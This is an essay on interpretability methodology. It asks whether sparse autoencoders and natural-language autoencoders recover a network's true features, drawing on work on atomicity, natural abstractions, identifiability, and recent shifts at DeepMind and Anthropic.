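Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, gives a working definition of a true feature with three conditions. The feature is a direction that encodes a reasonably monosemantic quantity, such as the model's confidence that a concept is present. It has a causal role, meaning that turning it on or off changes the output in an understandable way. It is also atomic, so a mixture of two true features doesn't automatically count as a third, even if it meets the other two conditions.

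Atomicity matters most here, because "the" in mathematical prose could easily meet the other two conditions. It is also the hardest condition to apply. The atom (0.71, 0.71) is a mixture of the standard axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). But (1, 0) is equally a mixture of the turned axes, since

(1, 0) ≈ 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71)

Determining which pair is atomic requires some fact beyond the geometry, such as which pair varies independently or which pair the later layers read.

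The facts that would identify a network's natural features can conflict. Suppose a network represents animals by their attributes, such as large, grey and having a trunk for an elephant. The attributes vary freely across animals, which suggests that they are the basic features. But a later layer may use this combination of attributes to look up facts about elephants, which gives the combination a causal role of its own. A dictionary of attributes would reconstruct the network's representation of every animal but make the elephant circuit hard to see.

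The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* adds the requirement that true features be a property of the model's weights that researchers can recognize without the full dataset. An SAE isn't designed to meet this requirement, because it learns from activations, and how often a feature occurs in them affects which atoms it learns.

### The case for recovery

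The argument that an SAE can recover the features a network uses has four premises:

1. The network represents its features as directions.
2. Only a few features are present in any one activation.
3. The dictionary that scores best on the training criterion is the one the network uses.
4. Training finds that dictionary.

Cammarata rejects the idea behind all four premises, that a network has a hidden dictionary of features to extract. On his account, the neurons are already the units. Among researchers who look for a dictionary, sparsity is the least controversial premise. Dense signals, such as a token's position, are exceptions, but researchers can locate the subspace these signals occupy and treat it separately.

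Till rejects the premise about the criterion. Suppose that three perpendicular features each have strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone in 20% of activations, feature 2 alone in 20%, both together in 20%, and feature 3 alone in 1%. The remaining activations are zero. An SAE with three latents could learn either of these dictionaries:

| Atoms | Average squared error | Average sum of weights | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
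|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 0 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Feature 1, feature 2 and their mixture | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.078 |

The dictionary with the mixture has the lower loss, although it leaves out feature 3. The true dictionary has a lower loss only if λ is below about 0.08. With a fourth latent, the SAE could also represent feature 3 here. But if the strengths of features 1 and 2 varied, the SAE might use the extra latent for a mixture in different proportions.

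Till explains feature splitting in the same way. Bricken and colleagues suggested that larger SAEs approach a very large set of closely packed true features, such as one for "the" in topology texts and another for "the" in complex analysis texts. On Till's account, the latents that seem to represent these features are mixtures of a few atomic features, and a larger SAE has room for rarer mixtures. Both accounts predict clusters of similar latents, so finding such clusters doesn't help decide between them.

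One reply is to change the criterion by penalizing similarity between atoms, as Till proposed. A commenter tried such a penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with an L0 of about 17 or 18 in both cases. Till had suggested that a much larger drop would count against the assumption that true features are nearly perpendicular. The small drop is therefore mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new atoms are true features.

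Whether two atoms are perpendicular also depends on how one measures angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the ordinary dot product with another inner product, which it presents as a better match for the geometry of a model's representations. Such a change can reverse a judgement about a dictionary. Consider the product

x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + 2x₂y₂

Under this product, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are perpendicular, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of −0.71. A penalty on similar atoms would now be lower for the absorbing dictionary from the "short" example than for the true one. Researchers who use such a penalty therefore need a reason for their choice of inner product.

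The same paper proves that its atoms are identifiable with SAEs whose latents have activation thresholds. It defines ideal atoms as stable and faithful, with faithfulness measured by R². Neurons have an R² of 1 but score only 0.5% on stability, so they don't qualify. Goodfire's researchers judge neurons by their causes and effects and reach the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is mostly about what a unit has to do, so more measurements of either kind wouldn't resolve it.

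Hindupur and colleagues raise a broader doubt about the criterion, because each type of encoder can capture only some arrangements of concepts. Researchers could choose an encoder to suit the arrangement only if they already knew it. The premise about training is easier to test, and it often fails. On artificial data, some SAE designs missed nearly all the features that another design recovered. Better training could fix this, but it would not help if the wrong dictionary scored better on the criterion.

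The most direct evidence for recovery comes from *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*. If atomic features exist and SAEs can find them, larger SAEs should recover a growing set of stable features. This prediction held for SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which turn each input into a vector. The paper also found evidence that SAEs recover features at every level of a hierarchy, and that SAEs trained on different data recover shared features.

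The growing set supports atomic features only to the extent that it would be less likely without them, and common mixtures might also reappear in larger and larger SAEs. For example, if the growing set were 90% likely with atomic features and 60% likely without them, observing it would raise a 50% belief in atomic features to only 60%. The result with different training data is more informative, because changing the data can change which mixtures are common.

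### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A separate argument for recovery is based on the structure of the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, some summaries of the world are useful to almost any learner, so very different learners end up with the same ones, because most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. For example, the temperature of a room matters to people outside it, but the path of each molecule hardly does.

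Suppose two learners each see a different set of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin. The order of heads and tails will differ between the two samples, but the share of heads in both will be close to the coin's true rate, say 70%, usually within one or two percentage points. This rate is all a learner can use from one sample to predict the other, so both learners have a reason to keep it and forget the rest.

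If the hypothesis is true, features that are natural to a network will often be natural to people too, because both have learned from the same world. This would make it more likely that the features a network uses can be described well.

Learners can agree on what to remember and still represent it with directions that differ in sign or basis. The sign differs if one learner stores the share of coin flips that land heads, 0.7, and another stores the share that land tails, 0.3. Both numbers contain the same information, but one rises when the other falls. The basis may differ if one learner describes rectangles by width and height, and another by area and proportions. On a logarithmic scale, area is the sum of width and height, and proportion is their difference, so the two descriptions differ by a 45° rotation, apart from scale.

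*An Ontology of Representations* criticizes a related claim, that networks converge on a single representation of reality. The essay calls this a metaphysical wager that reality has a simple structure with few natural divisions, and that a network's bias toward simple solutions leads it to those divisions rather than to quirks of its design or training data.

Researchers can test for convergence without settling what reality is like, by training networks of different designs on different data and comparing them. But networks that all learn from human writing may converge on human conventions. For example, many language models represent the seven-day week, which is useful to any system that learns from human text but exists only because people adopted it.

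### The strong feature hypothesis

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) argues against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes with is represented linearly.

The strong feature hypothesis also assumes that each feature's direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would then completely describe the model. Some AI safety plans depend on this. If researchers could list every feature and check that none is dangerous, they would have a guarantee about the whole model.

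Smith objects to the assumption about meaning, first because it isn't clear which concepts count as simple. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and nothing determines whether a network should have a feature for "greyhound" as well. Some useful variables may also correspond to nothing in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone comparing the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it means. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning lies in its use within the network. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, although their strongest activations across the dataset suggested a narrower role.

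Smith's other main objection concerns tacit representation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as if it knows something without storing that knowledge as a separate item. Suppose a game program chooses between two moves. After move A, the opponent can leave it with 3 points or 5. After move B, the opponent can leave it with 1 point or 9. The program values each move by its worst outcome, so it values A at 3 and B at 1 and chooses A. It stores these two values, but it doesn't store a reason such as "B is a trap". If the search went 200 moves deep, the only explanation of the choice might be the search itself.

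A model could also pursue a goal that no direction in its activations represents. Many animals, for example, behave in ways that spread their genes, but they do so through separate habits and have no internal representation of that aim.

One reply is that language models may not work this way. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to prove that tacit knowledge is possible. Another reply is that tacit knowledge would only make a catalogue of features incomplete. A network can represent some things tacitly and others as directions, and an SAE might still find all the directions. On this view, searching for features still makes sense, but a catalogue with no latent for deception wouldn't show that the model can't deceive.

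Even an explicit feature may explain less than it seems to. A latent for Arabic text could depend only on the letters or also on grammar, and we can't tell which from its label. Smith later judged the essay too cautious and thought its title should have said the hypothesis was wrong.

### Useful decompositions

A dictionary can be useful even if it isn't an inventory of a network's parts. Engineers can split the force on a block on a slope into horizontal and vertical parts, or into parts along the slope and perpendicular to it. Both pairs add up to the same force, and neither is more real than the other, but the second pair makes it easier to work out whether the block will slide.

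Leask and colleagues treat dictionaries this way when they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. This view doesn't assume that there is one right dictionary to recover. A defender of natural features can reply that the slope is real and explains why one way of splitting the force works better. Similarly, if one dictionary consistently gave simpler and more accurate predictions about interventions, some fact about the network should explain that. This is a good reply, but so far no dictionary has done best at every task.

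Philosophers of science have met the same problem in cases where scientists sometimes hope to learn something new from the features a network has picked up in their data. Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, distinguish mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features. For example, a network that detects a disease from scans has weights that respond to some pattern. The pattern may help to separate sick patients from healthy ones only because the hospital with the sickest patients uses a particular scanner. It is a real-world feature in the relevant sense only if it comes from the disease.

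Yao and Hagar argue that scientists can choose among many such features and that the network doesn't determine the choice. They recommend that researchers be open about how they select features and allow for more than one choice. Their argument concerns supervised learning, but they expect it to apply to unsupervised learning too, since choosing an unsupervised method also takes judgement.

They reject the inference that a network's success reveals a single real feature behind it. New data can often supply the missing evidence. For example, scanning the same patients on a different machine would show whether the pattern comes from the scanner or the disease. However, two features will remain indistinguishable if they occur together under every condition anyone can arrange.

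*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) sets out the harsher objection that it seems impossible to learn about a phenomenon from a network's structure, because neurons tend to mix features and some weights may mean nothing. Sullivan has replied that networks do represent the phenomena they model. The objection also relies on neurons being hard to interpret, so it would be much weaker if Goodfire's results hold up.

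### Agreement and correctness

A middle position distinguishes statistical from structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability, the kind discussed so far, requires only that separate runs agree. Structural identifiability also requires the features they agree on to be the ones the network uses.

Suppose a machine multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the output is always six times the input. We can infer that ab = 6, but we can't tell 2 and 3 from 1 and 6. If a researcher adds a rule that selects the positive pair with the smallest sum, every analysis will give a = b ≈ 2.45. The answer is now statistically identifiable, but the machine may still be using 2 and 3. Similarly, a sparsity penalty can make every run learn an absorbed latent, so the runs can agree without recovering the model's natural features.

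Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient to show that the selected features are natural. The runs need to agree only on what the network uses, which may be a whole plane rather than particular axes within it. Studies that compared SAEs trained with different random seeds found that part of each dictionary did not agree between runs.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate of a parameter in a statistical model. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many locations that some passed the statistical test by chance. Similarly, if we test 16,000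 latents for a link to some concept and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, we should expect 16 false positives.

Méloux and colleagues don't deny that recovery is possible, but they argue that a plausible explanation isn't evidence of it, because many methods also produce plausible explanations for random networks. They want researchers to state how uncertain an explanation is and to test it against specific alternatives. For an SAE latent, the alternatives include that an untrained network would produce a similar latent, or that the latent has absorbed its parent. Such tests can only compare hypotheses that someone has thought of, so if the network works in some other way, even the best of them will be wrong.

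### From dictionaries to text

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended that researchers test their methods on current models using proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem.

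*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The change is partly due to urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Neither team is relying on finding all natural features soon, but given that urgency, Anthropic's change is not strong evidence that such features don't exist.

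One way to translate activations is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation x into a few paragraphs of text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

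‖x − R(text)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The trained systems explained 60–80% of the variance.

This loss has the same ambiguity as a dictionary's reconstruction error. If the verbalizer recodes its text by any reversible rule and the reconstructor undoes the rule, the error stays the same. For example, the verbalizer could swap the words "reward" and "penalty" throughout its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content.

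The text is readable because of how training starts. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. This initial training alone explained 30–40% of the variance. They then used a penalty to discourage the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. The style of the original summaries persisted throughout training. Researchers therefore still face a selection problem, but they now have to choose a starting point instead of a dictionary.

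Several tests suggest that the words in the verbalizer's text keep their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend on a code hidden in the exact wording. The verbalizer could still consistently swap "reward" and "penalty" in a way that survives paraphrasing, but an intervention can detect this. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector. If the words had been swapped, the edit should have pushed the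 model toward even numbers.

Using text also avoids some of the problems of dictionaries. It requires no fixed list of atoms, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size, and no sparsity penalty rewards mixtures. But the verbalizer has to paraphrase or omit a feature that has no name, such as Smith's counter, so the method favours features that are natural to people. Some of the features it misses may account for part of the 20–40% of the variance that remains unexplained.

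The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, describes activations using the model's vocabulary instead of free text. It measures how small changes in an activation affect later computation, averages the results over many positions, and reads out the concepts in an activation as tokens. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts, and filters out spurious tokens. The vocabulary fixes the set of labels, but researchers still have to decide which readouts to keep.

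Researchers must similarly decide which of the verbalizer's claims to believe, because it often makes false ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. Researchers are thus again using agreement and reconstruction as their criteria.

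These checks used claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model believes are harder to verify, and the best support for them comes from outside the method. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.
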